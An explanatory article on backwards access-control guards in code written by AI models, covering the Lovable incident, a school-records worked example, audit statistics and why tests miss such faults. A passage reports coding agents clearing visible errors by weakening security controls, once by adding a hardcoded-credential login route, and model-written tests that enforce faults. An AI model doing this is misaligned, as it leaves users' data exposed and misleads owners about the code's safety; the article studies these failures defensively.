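# Detecting Backwards Access Control in Code Written by AI Models

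## What it means for access control to be backwards

Access control is the set of rules and code that decide which caller may do what to which resource, such as who may read a message, change a price, or delete an account. A program can get this wrong by admitting a caller its owner wants to keep out or by rejecting one its owner wants to admit. Access control is backwards when the code for the decision exists but does the opposite of what the owner intended. Programmers made this mistake long before language models wrote code. It matters more now because AI models write whole applications for people who cannot read the code, and a reversed rule runs without errors and looks much like a correct one.

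### The Lovable incident

In February 2026 Taimur Khan, a technology entrepreneur, found 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical, in an education application on Lovable, a service that turns a plain-language description into a working web application. The application generated exams and graded students' answers, and it had more than 100,000 views on Lovable's Discover page. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that the worst flaw was logic that gave anonymous visitors full access and blocked logged-in users. It also reports that 18,697 user records were exposed, 4,538 of them student accounts.

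Khan's own wording, which TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* quotes, is plainer: "The logic says: if you're a logged-in user, deny access." A visitor with no account could read every user's data, remove accounts, alter credit balances and send mass email. Serenities AI, in *Lovable App Exposes 18,000 Users*, prints the code responsible:

```sql
IF auth.role() = 'authenticated' THEN
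  RAISE EXCEPTION 'Access denied';
END IF;
```

The application kept its data in Supabase, a hosted database service. In Supabase, `auth.role()` returns `authenticated` for callers who have logged in and `anon` for those who have not. The middle line aborts the function, so a logged-in caller gets an error, while the function keeps running for a caller with no account.

The code may be unreliable, because Serenities AI sells a competing platform and wrote at second hand, and neither TechRadar nor The Next Web reproduces any code. It does match Khan's sentence, and SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak*, summarising a report in The Register, describes a malformed function with the same behaviour. Only Serenities AI reports that the error recurred in several critical functions, but this is easy to believe, since deleting an account and sending mass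 email would normally be separate functions, each with its own check.

It is harder to establish what the owner intended the check to do. Khan read it as a rule for admitting logged-in users with its condition flipped, which changing `=` to `<>` would repair. But the repaired version would let any student with an account delete other people's accounts. The owner is very unlikely to have wanted that, so the intended rule for the more dangerous functions was probably narrower. The owner may instead have meant to reserve some functions for their own server code, which has a third status in Supabase, `service_role`. Someone with that aim who thought of logged-in users as the only outsiders could write exactly these lines. The mistake would then be overlooking visitors who weren't logged in, rather than flipping the comparison. It is unclear from the press accounts which mistake occurred.

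They also do not explain how the application seemed to work while it refused its intended users. TechRadar reports only that the backend looked functional. One guess is that the faulty functions were administrative ones that ordinary teachers and students never called; another is that server code called them and passed the check. Khan reported the findings to Lovable's support channel, and Lovable closed the ticket without responding. Its public position is that customers decide whether to act on the security scan it offers before publication.

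### Authentication, authorization, guards and roles

The fault in the education application was in *authorization*, which decides what a caller may do, although The Next Web and Serenities AI both call it inverted authentication logic. *Authentication* establishes who the caller is, usually with a password or a token that the caller's browser sends with each request. The application identified logged-in callers correctly, but the rule that used the identification was wrong.

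In two other cases, authorization failed even though authentication worked. In April 2026 a researcher disclosed that anyone with a free Lovable account could fetch another user's source code and database credentials in as few as five requests, according to The Next Web. The attacker's login was valid, but it should not have given access to someone else's project. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-GQ8G77M4 · supabase/auth* reports a subtler example that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found in Supabase's login software. On every request from a logged-in user, the software loads that user's record, which includes the end date of any ban imposed by an administrator, but it never checks that date. A banned user who already holds an access token can keep using it until it expires.

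A *guard* is code that allows or refuses a request, and its location matters as much as its logic. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) explains that applications on Supabase send requests to the database directly from the visitor's browser, using a public key that anyone can copy from the page's source. What a visitor can read then depends entirely on row-level security, the database rules that determine which rows of a table each caller may see or change. Hiding the "delete" button doesn't protect the data, because a visitor can send the same request without using the page. In the Lovable case, this required only a browser and cURL, a common command-line tool for sending web requests.

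A *role* is a label that groups callers for these rules. The word causes some confusion because an application and its database may use different sets of labels. A school application might use student, teacher and administrator. Supabase's built-in `authenticated` label covers all three, so a guard that checks only that label cannot distinguish a student from the head of the school.

### Two policies and where they disagree

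A precise account of the fault needs two functions. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, supply them as groundwork for a study of automated repair. Let Q be the set of all requests that an application could receive. Each request combines a caller, an operation and a resource, such as "this student, delete, that grade". The *intended policy* assigns to every request the answer that the owner wants:

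P : Q → {allow, refuse}

The *implemented policy* assigns the answer that the code gives:

P_impl : Q → {allow, refuse}

Where the functions disagree, they can do so in only two ways:

- wrongful permits = { q ∈ Q : P(q) = refuse and P_impl(q) = allow }
- wrongful refusals = { q ∈ Q : P(q) = allow and P_impl(q) = refuse }

The code is correct exactly when the sets of wrongful permits and wrongful refusals are both empty. Liu and colleagues call an application vulnerable when it has at least one wrongful permit, and they class wrongful refusals as defects of function or availability. This division makes sense for security work because a refusal leaks nothing, but a vulnerability report may therefore leave out the wrongful refusals that a backwards rule causes. An *inverted guard* is a guard that is present but decides the opposite of the intended policy for at least one kind of caller. A *full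 inversion* permits everything that P refuses and refuses everything that P allows.

Anyone with a copy of the application can observe P_impl by sending requests and recording the responses. P is harder to determine because it exists in the owner's head or in the rules of the owner's trade. Liu and colleagues note that owners rarely document P, and that the source code is often its only real specification. In that case, if a rule in the code is backwards, the only written record of the intended policy is wrong.

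Inspecting the guard alone cannot fill this gap. The three lines from the Lovable application would be correct in front of a function that creates new accounts, because someone who has already logged in has no reason to sign up again and anonymous visitors are the callers the function is for. The same lines are a serious vulnerability in the Lovable application only because P is different there.

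### A missing check is a different fault

An operation with no guard has a *missing check*. In the notation above, P_impl(q) = allow for every request q to that operation. The set of wrongful permits contains every request that the owner wanted to refuse, and the set of wrongful refusals is empty, so legitimate users notice nothing.

Most published evidence about AI-built applications either concerns faults of this kind or leaves the kind unspecified. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) describes the simplest form, in which some AI building tools made new applications public unless the user found and changed the setting. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined applications whose owners had AI models write the code from plain-language instructions ("vibe coding"). Broken access control was the largest class of vulnerability, with 339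 cases (28.58% of the total), which the study attributes to missing or incomplete checks.

A scan from outside cannot always distinguish a missing or overly broad access rule from an inverted one. The Hamburg security firm Crissy Field examined 34,545 Lovable projects that used Supabase and found 24,664 pages that sent database entries to a visitor who had not logged in. Some of that data may have been public on purpose. The firm withheld the exact faults to avoid giving attackers instructions, and KIberblick points to the familiar pattern of access rules that are absent or too broad. An inverted rule would have looked the same, because a visitor who has not logged in can see only how the application treats such visitors. To tell the faults apart, a tester has to log in and check whether the application then denies access.

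Official labels are of limited help. CVE-2025-48757 is the entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities for an earlier weakness in Lovable's generated sites, which let anonymous attackers read and write database tables. Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) reproduces the entry. It blames an "insufficient" row-level security policy and files the weakness under incorrect authorization, although missing authorization has a category of its own. "Insufficient" could cover a table with no rules, a table with rules that are too generous, or a rule that is the wrong way round. (Lovable disputes the entry, on the ground that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the customer's own data.)

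A tool or reviewer searching for unprotected operations will catch a missing check but pass over an inverted one. The inverted check is in the right place and looks like protection, with an "Access denied" message in it.

### A worked example: deleting a grade

Consider a small school-records application with four kinds of caller: a visitor who has not logged in, a student, the teacher responsible for a given record, and an administrator. One operation is enough for the purpose, deleting a grade. The record's teacher and an administrator may do it. A visitor and a student may not. A correct guard in Python looks like this:

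```python
def may_delete(caller, grade):
    return caller.role == "admin" or caller.id == grade.teacher_id

def delete_grade(caller, grade):
    if not may_delete(caller, grade):
        raise Forbidden()
    grade.delete()
```

The first function expresses the rule, and the `if` statement in the second is the guard. `raise Forbidden()` stops the request before the deletion. Three faulty versions replace only the guard's condition.

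**Version A** loses the word `not`:

```python
    if may_delete(caller, grade):
        raise Forbidden()
```

The rule is still right, but the code acts on it in reverse, so all four decisions flip. The students can delete grades and the teacher cannot.

**Version B** is the Lovable guard in Python:

```python
    if caller.is_logged_in:
        raise Forbidden()
```

The backwards check refuses the student, the teacher and the administrator, and admits the visitor. Three of these four decisions are wrong. Refusing the student is correct, but the reason for the refusal is unrelated to being a student.

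**Version C** names the caller whom the programmer was worried about:

```python
    if caller.role == "student":
        raise Forbidden()
```

Students cannot delete grades; everyone else can, and "everyone else" includes visitors. This guard is *fail-open*, meaning that it grants access when the caller is one the code did not foresee. It is an easy mistake to make. Someone picturing a school pictures teachers and students, and a person with no account does not come to mind. (The guard would also admit a teacher from another class. The example leaves out that fifth kind of caller to keep the table small.)

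| Caller | Intended policy | Version A | Version B | Version C | No guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | refuse | allow (wrongful permit) | allow (wrongful permit) | allow (wrongful permit) | allow (wrongful permit) |
| Student | refuse | allow (wrongful permit) | refuse | refuse | allow (wrongful permit) |
| Record's teacher | allow | refuse (wrongful refusal) | refuse (wrongful refusal) | allow | allow |
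| Administrator | allow | refuse (wrongful refusal) | refuse (wrongful refusal) | allow | allow |
| Wrong decisions | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

With four callers and two possible answers for each, there are 2⁴ = 16 policies the code could implement for this operation, and only one is right. Version A gets all four decisions wrong. Version C gets one wrong, which is fewer than having no guard at all. But the number of wrong decisions is a poor guide to harm, because Version C still lets anyone on the internet delete every grade in the school.

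### What running the code reveals

An *execution check* is any check that builds or runs the code, such as compilation, a demonstration or a test suite. All three faulty versions load without an error because each consists of a valid condition and a valid refusal. Differences appear only when someone calls the function, and they depend on who the caller is.

Suppose the owner tests the application by logging in as a teacher and deleting a grade. Versions A and B both refuse the request, so the owner sees that the feature is broken and will ask for a repair before going any further. A full inversion refuses every legitimate user, so the fault shows whenever one of them attempts the operation. But an operation that teachers use only once a term can stay broken for months, and something similar may explain how the Lovable application stayed in use with a guard like Version B's.

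Version C correctly lets the teacher's deletion through. A careful owner might then log in as a student, try again, and be correctly refused. In this example, Version C makes the wrong decision only for a caller who has no account, sees no delete button and has to construct the request by hand.

A real site behaved much like this in 2025. The *statement on CVE 2025 48757* (2025) describes a follow-up test on 24 May of Linkable, a paid site that a Lovable employee maintained. Row-level security appeared to be active for requests from logged-in users. The tester then removed the authorization header, the part of a web request that carries the proof of login. The database treated the caller as anonymous and dropped every restriction on both reading and writing. The cause could have been a reversed rule or a missing one, but either way, a customer using the site's own pages would have had no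 reason to remove that header.

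## The forms the error takes and how often audits find it

The test of Linkable did not show whether its database had a reversed rule or no rule, because an outside tester sees only the program's answers. Someone who can read the code can see how the rule went wrong. The seven forms below are common ways a guard can be present and still give the wrong answer. The list is not complete, and one line of code can belong to two forms. Most of the examples use the school-records application and its rule for deleting a grade.

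### Reversed conditions

The simplest form is a *flipped comparison*. Suppose the application ranks its callers by number, with 0 for a visitor, 1 for a student, 2 for a teacher and 3 for an administrator, and the owner wants to admit ranks of 2 and above:

```python
def may_delete(caller):
    return caller.rank <= 2      # should be >=
```

The visitor and the student can now delete grades and the administrator cannot, so the flip causes both wrongful permits and wrongful refusals. The rule still gives the correct result for the teacher, whose value of 2 satisfies both comparisons. Only the administrator would notice the error, and an administrator may seldom delete a grade. A flipped equality test is easier to spot. If `==` becomes `!=` in a rule that lets students read their own reports, each student can read every report except their own, and the first one to log in will complain.

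In the next form, the condition picks out the right group but the code then *refuses the wrong group*:

```python
if caller.role in ("teacher", "admin"):
    raise Forbidden()
grade.delete()
```

Programmers write some guards to list the callers to admit and then perform the operation, and others to list the callers to refuse and then raise an error. This fragment lists the callers to admit but then raises the error meant for everyone else. All four decisions are wrong, as in Version A, and teachers see an error the first time they try to delete a grade. The guard in the Lovable incident has the same structure.

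### Callers the programmer did not foresee

A *list of the refused* is a mistake where the owner needed a list of the admitted:

```python
REFUSED = {"visitor", "student"}
def may_delete(caller):
    return caller.role not in REFUSED
```

This guard is correct for the four callers in the example, but it fails when the school gives accounts to parents. "Parent" is not in the set, so parents can delete grades even though nobody has changed the guard. The error only allows actions that should be denied. Ordinary users don't notice it, since a parent's page would probably have no delete button.

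People made this mistake in widely used software before AI models wrote code. The Unix command `sudo` lets a user run a program under another account, and it can be set to allow any account except root, which has full control of the system. In 2019 Joe Vennix, of Apple's security team, found that a user under this rule could run programs as root by asking for account number −1 (CVE-2019-14287). Root's number is 0, so `sudo` did not match −1 to the forbidden account and allowed the request. But the system function that switches accounts treats −1 as an instruction to change nothing, and `sudo` itself runs as root, so the user's program ran as root too. A rule that listed the permitted accounts would have blocked the request, because −1 would not have been on the list.

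A *fail-open default* has the same effect by a different route:

```python
ALLOWED = {"student": False, "teacher": True, "admin": True}
def may_delete(caller):
    return ALLOWED.get(caller.role, True)
```

`get` returns its second argument for any role missing from the table. Here the programmer did consider unknown callers, and let them in. A visitor has no role and can therefore delete grades, while everyone with an account gets the correct permissions and notices nothing wrong. Again, every error grants access that should be denied. If the default were `False`, people whose role was left out of the table would be denied access and would soon report it. The same default can occur in error handling, when a lookup of the caller's role fails and the code continues anyway.

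### Conditions joined the wrong way

A correct guard for deleting a grade refuses a caller who is neither an administrator nor the record's teacher. It is easy to get this wrong by *confusing "and" with "or"*:

```python
if caller.role != "admin" or caller.id != grade.teacher_id:
    raise Forbidden()
```

The owner's sentence was probably "refuse unless the caller is an administrator or the record's teacher", and the code keeps the "or". By De Morgan's law, "not (A or B)" means "(not A) and (not B)", so the guard should refuse only callers who fail both tests. As written, it refuses anyone who fails either test, and admits only an administrator who is also the record's teacher. The error causes only wrongful refusals, which teachers notice at once.

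The opposite slip is quieter. Suppose that only the record's teacher may change a grade, and only while the term is open:

```python
if caller.id != grade.teacher_id and not term.is_open:
    raise Forbidden()
```

This guard refuses only callers who fail both tests, so during term it refuses nobody. Students and visitors can change grades, and the teacher has no reason to suspect a fault because the teacher's own changes go through. After the term closes, the teacher can still change grades, which is another wrongful permit.

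A caller who fails both tests also fails at least one, so a guard that refuses on "both" never refuses more callers than a guard that refuses on "either". Using one guard in place of the other can therefore only add refusals when the policy is "A or B", and only add permits when it is "A and B".

Exceptions cause a related problem. Suppose the school lets the record's teacher change a grade after the term has closed if the student has appealed. A programmer might write the *exception as a separate permission*:

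```python
if caller.id == grade.teacher_id and term.is_open:
    return True
if grade.under_appeal:
    return True
```

The exception for grades under appeal was supposed to lift only the time limit, but it also lifts the restriction on who may make the change. Anyone can therefore alter a grade under appeal, including the student who appealed. The code wrongly permits changes to only a handful of records, and nobody would notice until a grade changed for no apparent reason. The fix is to require the caller to be the grade's teacher in both cases: `caller.id == grade.teacher_id and (term.is_open or grade.under_appeal)`.

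PostgreSQL, the database system underneath Supabase, makes this mistake easy. By default, a caller can reach a row if any of the table's row-level policies allows it. Adding a second policy to tighten the first therefore doesn't restrict access, and may let in more people.

### A check whose result goes astray

In the last form, the rule itself is right but the program *ignores or misreads its result*:

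```python
if not caller.is_admin:      # should be caller.is_admin()
    raise Forbidden()
```

If `is_admin` is a function, its name without parentheses refers to the function itself, which Python treats as true, so a guard that begins `if not is_admin:` never refuses anyone. Calling the function but ignoring its result has the same effect. In both cases people who should be refused get access and nobody complains, just as if the check were missing, although a reader of the code will see one.

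Misreading the result of a check can also reverse every access decision. Some checking functions return nothing when the caller passes and a description of the problem when the caller fails. If a programmer treats any returned value as approval, the code admits callers who fail the check and refuses those who pass, which legitimate users notice immediately.

The X.Org server, which draws the windows on many Linux desktops, had a missing pair of parentheses in 2006. It often ran with root's powers even when an ordinary user had started it. A few of its start-up options were therefore too dangerous for ordinary users, since one of them could load code of the user's choosing. The guard on those options was a line of C:

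```c
if (getuid() == 0 || geteuid != 0)
```

`getuid()` returns the account that started the program, and `geteuid()` returns the account whose powers the program has. The programmer wanted to accept the options if root had started the server, or if the server had no special powers to abuse. But the code left out the parentheses after `geteuid`, so it tested the function's address in memory, which is never zero. Every user therefore passed the check, and on affected machines any local user could become root. Users had no reason to complain about the flaw, which is publicly catalogued as CVE-2006-0745. Coverity, a maker of code-analysis tools, found it.

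### Missing checks in deployed applications

Audits of AI-built applications have found far more missing checks than reversed ones, as far as their categories allow a comparison. The largest audit, *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, is the source of the 339 access-control faults mentioned earlier. Its researchers collected 9,041 open-source applications in which Claude Code or Lovable had written at least 90% of the code. Of these, 984 were live web applications, and the researchers chose 200 of them at random.

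Two coding agents, each given two sets of security instructions, audited every application and produced 11,150 raw reports. Removing duplicates left 2,125 candidates. Another agent traced each candidate through the code and tried a harmless attack on the live site, which cut the number to 1,287. Two of the researchers reviewed those by hand and kept 1,186.

Of the 200 applications, 64% had at least one fault in access control. The researchers rated 268 of the 339 access control faults (79%) critical or high in severity, compared with 66% of all the vulnerabilities. Most of the 339 (261) were in server code.

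The study does not count missing and incomplete checks separately. In one example, plainly a missing check, an agent wrote a check for a new group of routes (the addresses at which an application accepts requests) but left 11 older routes without it. "Incomplete" is harder to interpret, because it could describe either a denylist that omits one name or an exception that has lost its restriction.

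The researchers also tested how often such faults recur. They chose 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each application to its state before the fault, and had an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models repeat the original task. With a short, non-expert prompt, the vulnerability returned in 54 of 210 runs (26%). Adding a request for production-ready code lowered this to 11%, while a detailed technical prompt raised it to 46%, apparently because the agent followed the instructions more literally. These figures cover all classes of vulnerability, so the rate for access control alone could differ. They suggest that any measured frequency depends heavily on how the prompt is worded.

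In March 2025, Matt Palmer and Kody Low scanned 1,645 applications that Lovable featured on its site and found a much lower figure. Both worked for Replit, a competitor, according to *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025). Their script opened each home page, recorded the requests that the page sent to outside services, and changed each request to fetch all the data available at that address. The *statement on CVE 2025 48757* reports that 303 addresses in 170 applications (10.3%) had inadequate row-level security.

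The gap between 10.3% and 64% is probably due more to differences in method than to differences between the applications. Palmer and Low's script checked only home pages and never logged in, whereas the later audit covered all the source code. The 10.3% figure is therefore better read as a minimum.

Their disclosure email to Lovable describes projects where row-level security was missing or set incorrectly, again without separate counts. Lovable responded with a security scan, but Albergotti reports that the scan checked only whether access controls were enabled, so it would have passed an inverted rule.

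### Checks that rely on the wrong evidence

Some access checks apply the right rule to every kind of caller but still admit an attacker because the program misclassifies the caller. These checks are wrong but not inverted. The clearest examples come from *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*, a 2026 University of Turku master's thesis by Abdul Ali Khan (not the Taimur Khan who examined the Lovable application). Khan had GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write five kinds of backend (the part of an application that runs on the server) five times, for a total of 75. Newer models have since overtaken all three. The prompts described the features and gave no security advice.

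Khan ran automated scanners on all 75 programs and then audited 30 by hand, taking the three best and three worst for each of the five tasks by the scanners' counts. Of those 30, 22 (73%) had at least one verified flaw. That rate is not an estimate for all 75, because Khan picked the extremes. One task was a document store in which administrators may delete, editors may update and viewers may only read. All six audited versions of it were vulnerable, and they accounted for 14 of the 45 flaws, more than the versions of any other task.

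In at least three of those six, the code that creates an account took the new user's role from the user's own request, so anyone could register as an administrator. An attacker who did so would pass even a correct administrator-only check on deletion.

The thesis is inconsistent on this point. It also says that none of the models provided public registration in this task, and gives that as the reason its scanner could not log in. But the DeepSeek code it prints has an account-creation route that requires no login, which supports the manual audit's finding. Because the scanner could not log in, the automated results show almost nothing about how these backends treat their three roles.

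A file-upload backend written by GPT-5.2 also had a fail-open default, applied to unknown files instead of unknown callers. It had a list of permitted file types, but checked it against a label that the sender attaches to the upload. When Khan left the label out, the backend accepted a Windows program.

Sygnia, a company that investigates security breaches, described a more damaging case in July 2026. It had tested a customer-onboarding application, built largely with Claude, at a financial institution. Tarre (2026), in *Sygnia finds AI onboarding flaw exposing client data*, puts the institution's client assets at $2 billion. Applicants without an account could return to a half-finished form, and the server would issue them a temporary access token. It required only the applicant's GUID, a long identifier for the application record, as proof. Anyone with another applicant's GUID could obtain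 that person's payment details and Social Security number.

The Next Web's *The AI wrote every security control. It skipped the question underneath* lists expiring tokens, limits on repeated requests and audit logs among the many security features around this decision. In the terms used earlier, the fault lay in authentication, since the server never established who was asking. It caused only wrongful permits, because the rightful applicant got in as well. Sygnia did not name the client, and it launched a commercial service for testing AI applications on the same day. The case illustrates the fault, but a single application cannot show how common it is.

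### Inverted guards, which no audit counts separately

None of these four audits gives a number for inverted guards. Apart from the Lovable code, the best published example comes from a smaller test by the security startup Tenzai. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports that Tenzai had five coding agents build the same three applications from identical prompts and found 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 resulting applications. Improper authorization was among the most common problems.

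21CTO's *Do AI Coding Agents Introduce Critical Security Flaws?*, a republished summary of the test, prints a routine that Claude wrote for deleting products from an online shop. Translated into Python and moved to the school, it looks like this:

```python
if caller.is_logged_in:
    if caller.role != "admin" and caller.id != grade.teacher_id:
        raise Forbidden()
grade.delete()
```

The inner check is correct, including its "and", but it runs only for callers who have logged in. Anyone else can delete a grade without being checked, so a student who is refused can log out and send the same request successfully. The guard is inverted for one kind of caller, and nobody using the site normally would notice. According to an abstract for a talk at AppSec Day Israel, apparently about the same test, the agents handled basic authorization but struggled as the rules became more complex, even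 with detailed guidance.

The audits' methods make inverted guards hard to count. The study of 200 applications kept only flaws that an attacker could exploit, which excludes wrongful refusals. An inverted guard could still appear in the results because it also grants access wrongly, but it would be grouped with missing checks. Palmer and Low's scan never logged in, so it had the same limit as Crissy Field's.

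Khan's classification comes closest to covering both directions, since it includes public routes that wrongly reject callers. However, it gives these lockouts the same weakness code as bypasses, and it counts any refusal on a private route as correct, even though the caller may have been entitled to access. Khan observes that Gemini's failures often blocked valid actions, but gives no count.

Another reason to expect few full inversions in deployed applications is that they lock out legitimate users, so developers are likely to notice and fix them. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* notes that when a model invents a function or database field, the mistake often breaks the application and someone corrects it during development. The mistakes that remain cause no obvious error.

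Correcting the error may remove the protection. The same study traces 100 of its 1,186 vulnerabilities to repairs in which an agent cleared a visible error by weakening a security control, mostly in access control. In one case, the agent responded to a login error by adding a second login route with hardcoded credentials. When the researchers repeated nine such tasks with the short prompt, the vulnerability came back in 13 of 27 runs. According to the study, a blocked operation can prompt such a repair, and this is also what a user would report if a guard were inverted. Some of the missing checks in these audits may therefore have started as inverted ones, although no audit has looked for this.

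If every inverted guard in the 200 applications was counted in the access-control category, there were at most 339 of them, in at most 64% of the applications. The true figure is probably far lower, since many of the published examples involve missing checks rather than inverted ones, but nobody has measured it.

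## Why passing tests do not reveal it

A test runs code and compares the result with the right answer. The source of that answer is called a *test oracle*. For a function that adds two numbers, the oracle is arithmetic. For a guard, it is the intended policy, which the owner of a small application has rarely written down. Someone testing a backwards guard may therefore never try a caller who gets the wrong decision, or may try one and mistake the wrong decision for the right one.

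### The oracle problem

The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described the difficulty in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982). Testers usually assume that they have an oracle, which is a way to tell whether an output is correct. Weyuker called a program non-testable when it has no oracle, or when using one would take too much effort. Some such programs compute an answer that nobody knows in advance, and others produce more output than anyone can check. She also included programs for which the tester's oracle is wrong because the tester misunderstands what the program should do.

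Access control errors are mostly misconceptions. Anyone who knows the policy can quickly tell whether an "allow" or a "refuse" is correct, but a programmer who forgot about visitors while writing Version C will probably forget them again while writing its tests.

Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, sort oracles by where the right answer comes from:

| Kind of oracle | Source of the right answer | Example for deleting a grade |
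|---|---|---|
| Specified | A formal statement of what the program should do | A written table of who may delete |
| Derived | Other material, such as documentation or an earlier version | Last month's version refused students |
| Implicit | Knowledge that applies to almost any program | The server should not crash |
| Human | A person's judgement | The head of the school looks at the result |

Implicit oracles take the least effort to use because they require no knowledge of what the program is for. A C program that writes past the end of a block of memory is wrong whatever its purpose. The operating system often stops such a program immediately, and when it doesn't, a tool such as AddressSanitizer can, by adding a check around each use of memory. Testers can therefore run a program on millions of random inputs and record which ones crash it.

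A wrong access decision produces no such signal. Web servers return one status code for a successful request and another for a forbidden one, and both are normal. A tool that treated every error as a fault would make matters worse, because it would report the correct guard for refusing a student and accept Version C when it let a visitor delete a grade. In the audit of 200 applications, the agents that removed security controls to clear a visible error were in effect following the same rule.

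### Two tests and sixteen tables

Suppose the school-records application has two tests for deleting a grade. One checks that the record's teacher can do it, and the other checks that an administrator can. The four callers give 16 possible tables of decisions, and the two tests fix the answer for two of the callers. Four tables remain:

| Visitor | Student | Teacher | Administrator | Guard that behaves this way |
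|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | refuse | allow | allow | The correct guard |
| allow | refuse | allow | allow | Version C |
| refuse | allow | allow | allow | A guard that only checks for a login |
| allow | allow | allow | allow | No guard |

The tests rule out the other 12 tables, including those of Versions A and B. But three of the four that pass are wrong, and every error in them is a wrongful permit. More tests of the same type would not help, because a test that checks that someone *can* do something fails only when the code denies access, so it cannot detect a wrongful permit.

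If an application makes *n* access decisions and the tests check *k* of them, 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ different tables of decisions pass. For example, an application with ten operations and four callers makes 40 decisions. If the owner wants to allow access in 20 of them and tests only those, just over a million tables (2²⁰) pass, and only one of them is correct.

Many teams judge their tests by *coverage*, the share of the code that runs during testing. Coverage can expose a missing test here, but it does not reveal the flaw. In Version C, the line that raises the error never runs when only a teacher and an administrator try to delete a grade, so a coverage report would show that line as untested. A careful tester would then add a test that a student is refused. Now every line of the guard has run, its condition has been both true and false, and all three tests pass, but a visitor can still delete every grade.

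### Tests that bypass the guard

Some tests check none of the four decisions, even though they appear to exercise the whole operation. Logging in is slow and awkward to automate, so programmers often replace it during testing with a *mock*, a stand-in that returns a prepared result. How much this hides depends on what the mock replaces. Many applications identify the caller and check permission in one function:

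```python
def require_permission(request, grade):
    caller = identify(request)
    if not may_delete(caller, grade):
        raise Forbidden()
    return caller
```

If the mock replaces `require_permission` and returns a teacher, neither the login nor the guard runs. The test then passes under all 16 tables, and would pass if the guard were missing. If the mock replaces only `identify`, the guard still runs, and the test checks the decision for whichever caller the mock returns. An administrator is a convenient choice because administrators can usually do everything, but a test that uses one does not check the decisions for the other three callers.

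A powerful database key causes the same problem. Tests for a Supabase application need to create and remove records freely, so their set-up code may connect with the `service_role` key, which bypasses row-level security. If a test uses the same connection for the request it is checking, the database never applies the rules. PostgreSQL also skips them for superusers and, by default, for a table's owner, so a test suite that connects with the account that created the tables can pass no matter what the rules are.

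The `service_role` key does not disable a guard inside a function, such as the one in the Lovable application. In a test that used this key, `auth.role()` would return `service_role`. Because that is not `authenticated`, the function would continue and the test would pass. The test would have checked only the application's own server, which is not one of the four callers in the table.

### When models write the tests

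Coding agents can write tests as quickly as they write code, but they also need an oracle, and the most readily available one is often the code itself. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) covers 20 model-based methods for writing assertions, the lines of a test that state the expected result. Of these methods, 75% give the model the program under test and 30% give it a specification.

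Suppose a model writes tests for Version C by working out what the guard does for each of the four callers and recording those results as the expected ones. One test expects an error for the student, and the other three, including the one for the visitor, expect success. All four tests pass, and together they rule out 15 of the 16 tables, leaving only the one that the code already implements.

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) summarises two earlier studies of tests written by models. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found that generated assertions tend to follow a program's actual behaviour instead of its intended behaviour. *On the Risk of Coding Before Testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) found that, on benchmarks of single functions, fault detection fell from 25% to about 14%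 when models generated tests from faulty code. Konstantinou and colleagues attribute the drop to a lack of independence, since the tests confirm the same reading of the task that produced the code.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) shows which part of a test goes wrong by distinguishing between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test *triggers* a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one, and *detects* the fault if its assertion also rejects the result. For Version C, a test that tries to delete a grade as a visitor would trigger the fault, and would detect it if it also expected a refusal.

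The study's five models wrote 233,300 programs for four benchmarks, and 73,785 were faulty. After discarding the easy faults, the researchers kept the hardest one for each model and task, 6,066 in all. Generated tests triggered 32% to 39% of them on average, depending on how the researchers selected the tests, but detected only 1% to 2%. Ordinary faults would be easier to find, so these are not general detection rates. But the gap between the two rates shows that the tests often triggered a fault and then accepted the wrong answer.

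### What happens to such tests later

A test that accepts a wrong answer can outlast the mistake that produced it. Charoosaei and colleagues studied this in the histories of SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python projects. They took 145 merged changes and added small faults, such as a reversed comparison, to the changed code. They kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect.

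Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, then wrote tests for each faulty change. It saw the code from before the change and the faulty code from after it, but never the correct version. It had up to six turns to produce a test that passed and covered the changed lines. The researchers ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code:

| Outcome of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
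|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the fault (fails only on the faulty code) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Enforces the fault (fails only on the correct code) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that enforced a fault outnumbered those that revealed one by between 3.5 and 6.5 to one. In one SciPy example, the artificial fault inverted a check for a missing argument, so that an ordinary call raised an error. The model wrote a test that expected the error. Between 37% and 57% of the enforcing tests expected an error of some sort, which matters for access control because a refusal is usually an error. The equivalent test for Version A would be:

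```python
def test_teacher_delete_is_forbidden():
    with pytest.raises(Forbidden):
        delete_grade(teacher, grade)
```

This test passes while the guard is backwards and fails once someone fixes the guard. That person must then work out whether the new code or the old test is wrong, and the test's name makes the old behaviour look deliberate.

The researchers carried 2,480 enforcing tests forward through as many as 49 later changes. At the end, 83% to 91% still enforced their fault. Almost all the others dropped out because someone had rewritten the faulty code, and only seven came to detect the fault. Tests the projects' developers wrote later caught 36% of these faults in SciPy, but 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

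Part of the problem is that many test generators keep a test only if it passes on the current code. A test that reveals a fault in that code must fail, so these tools revise or discard it. Charoosaei and colleagues have fault-revealing tests in their table only because they kept tests that were still failing after the last turn. They did not try removing the instruction to make the tests pass, so they cannot separate its effect from the model's own tendency to treat the code as correct.

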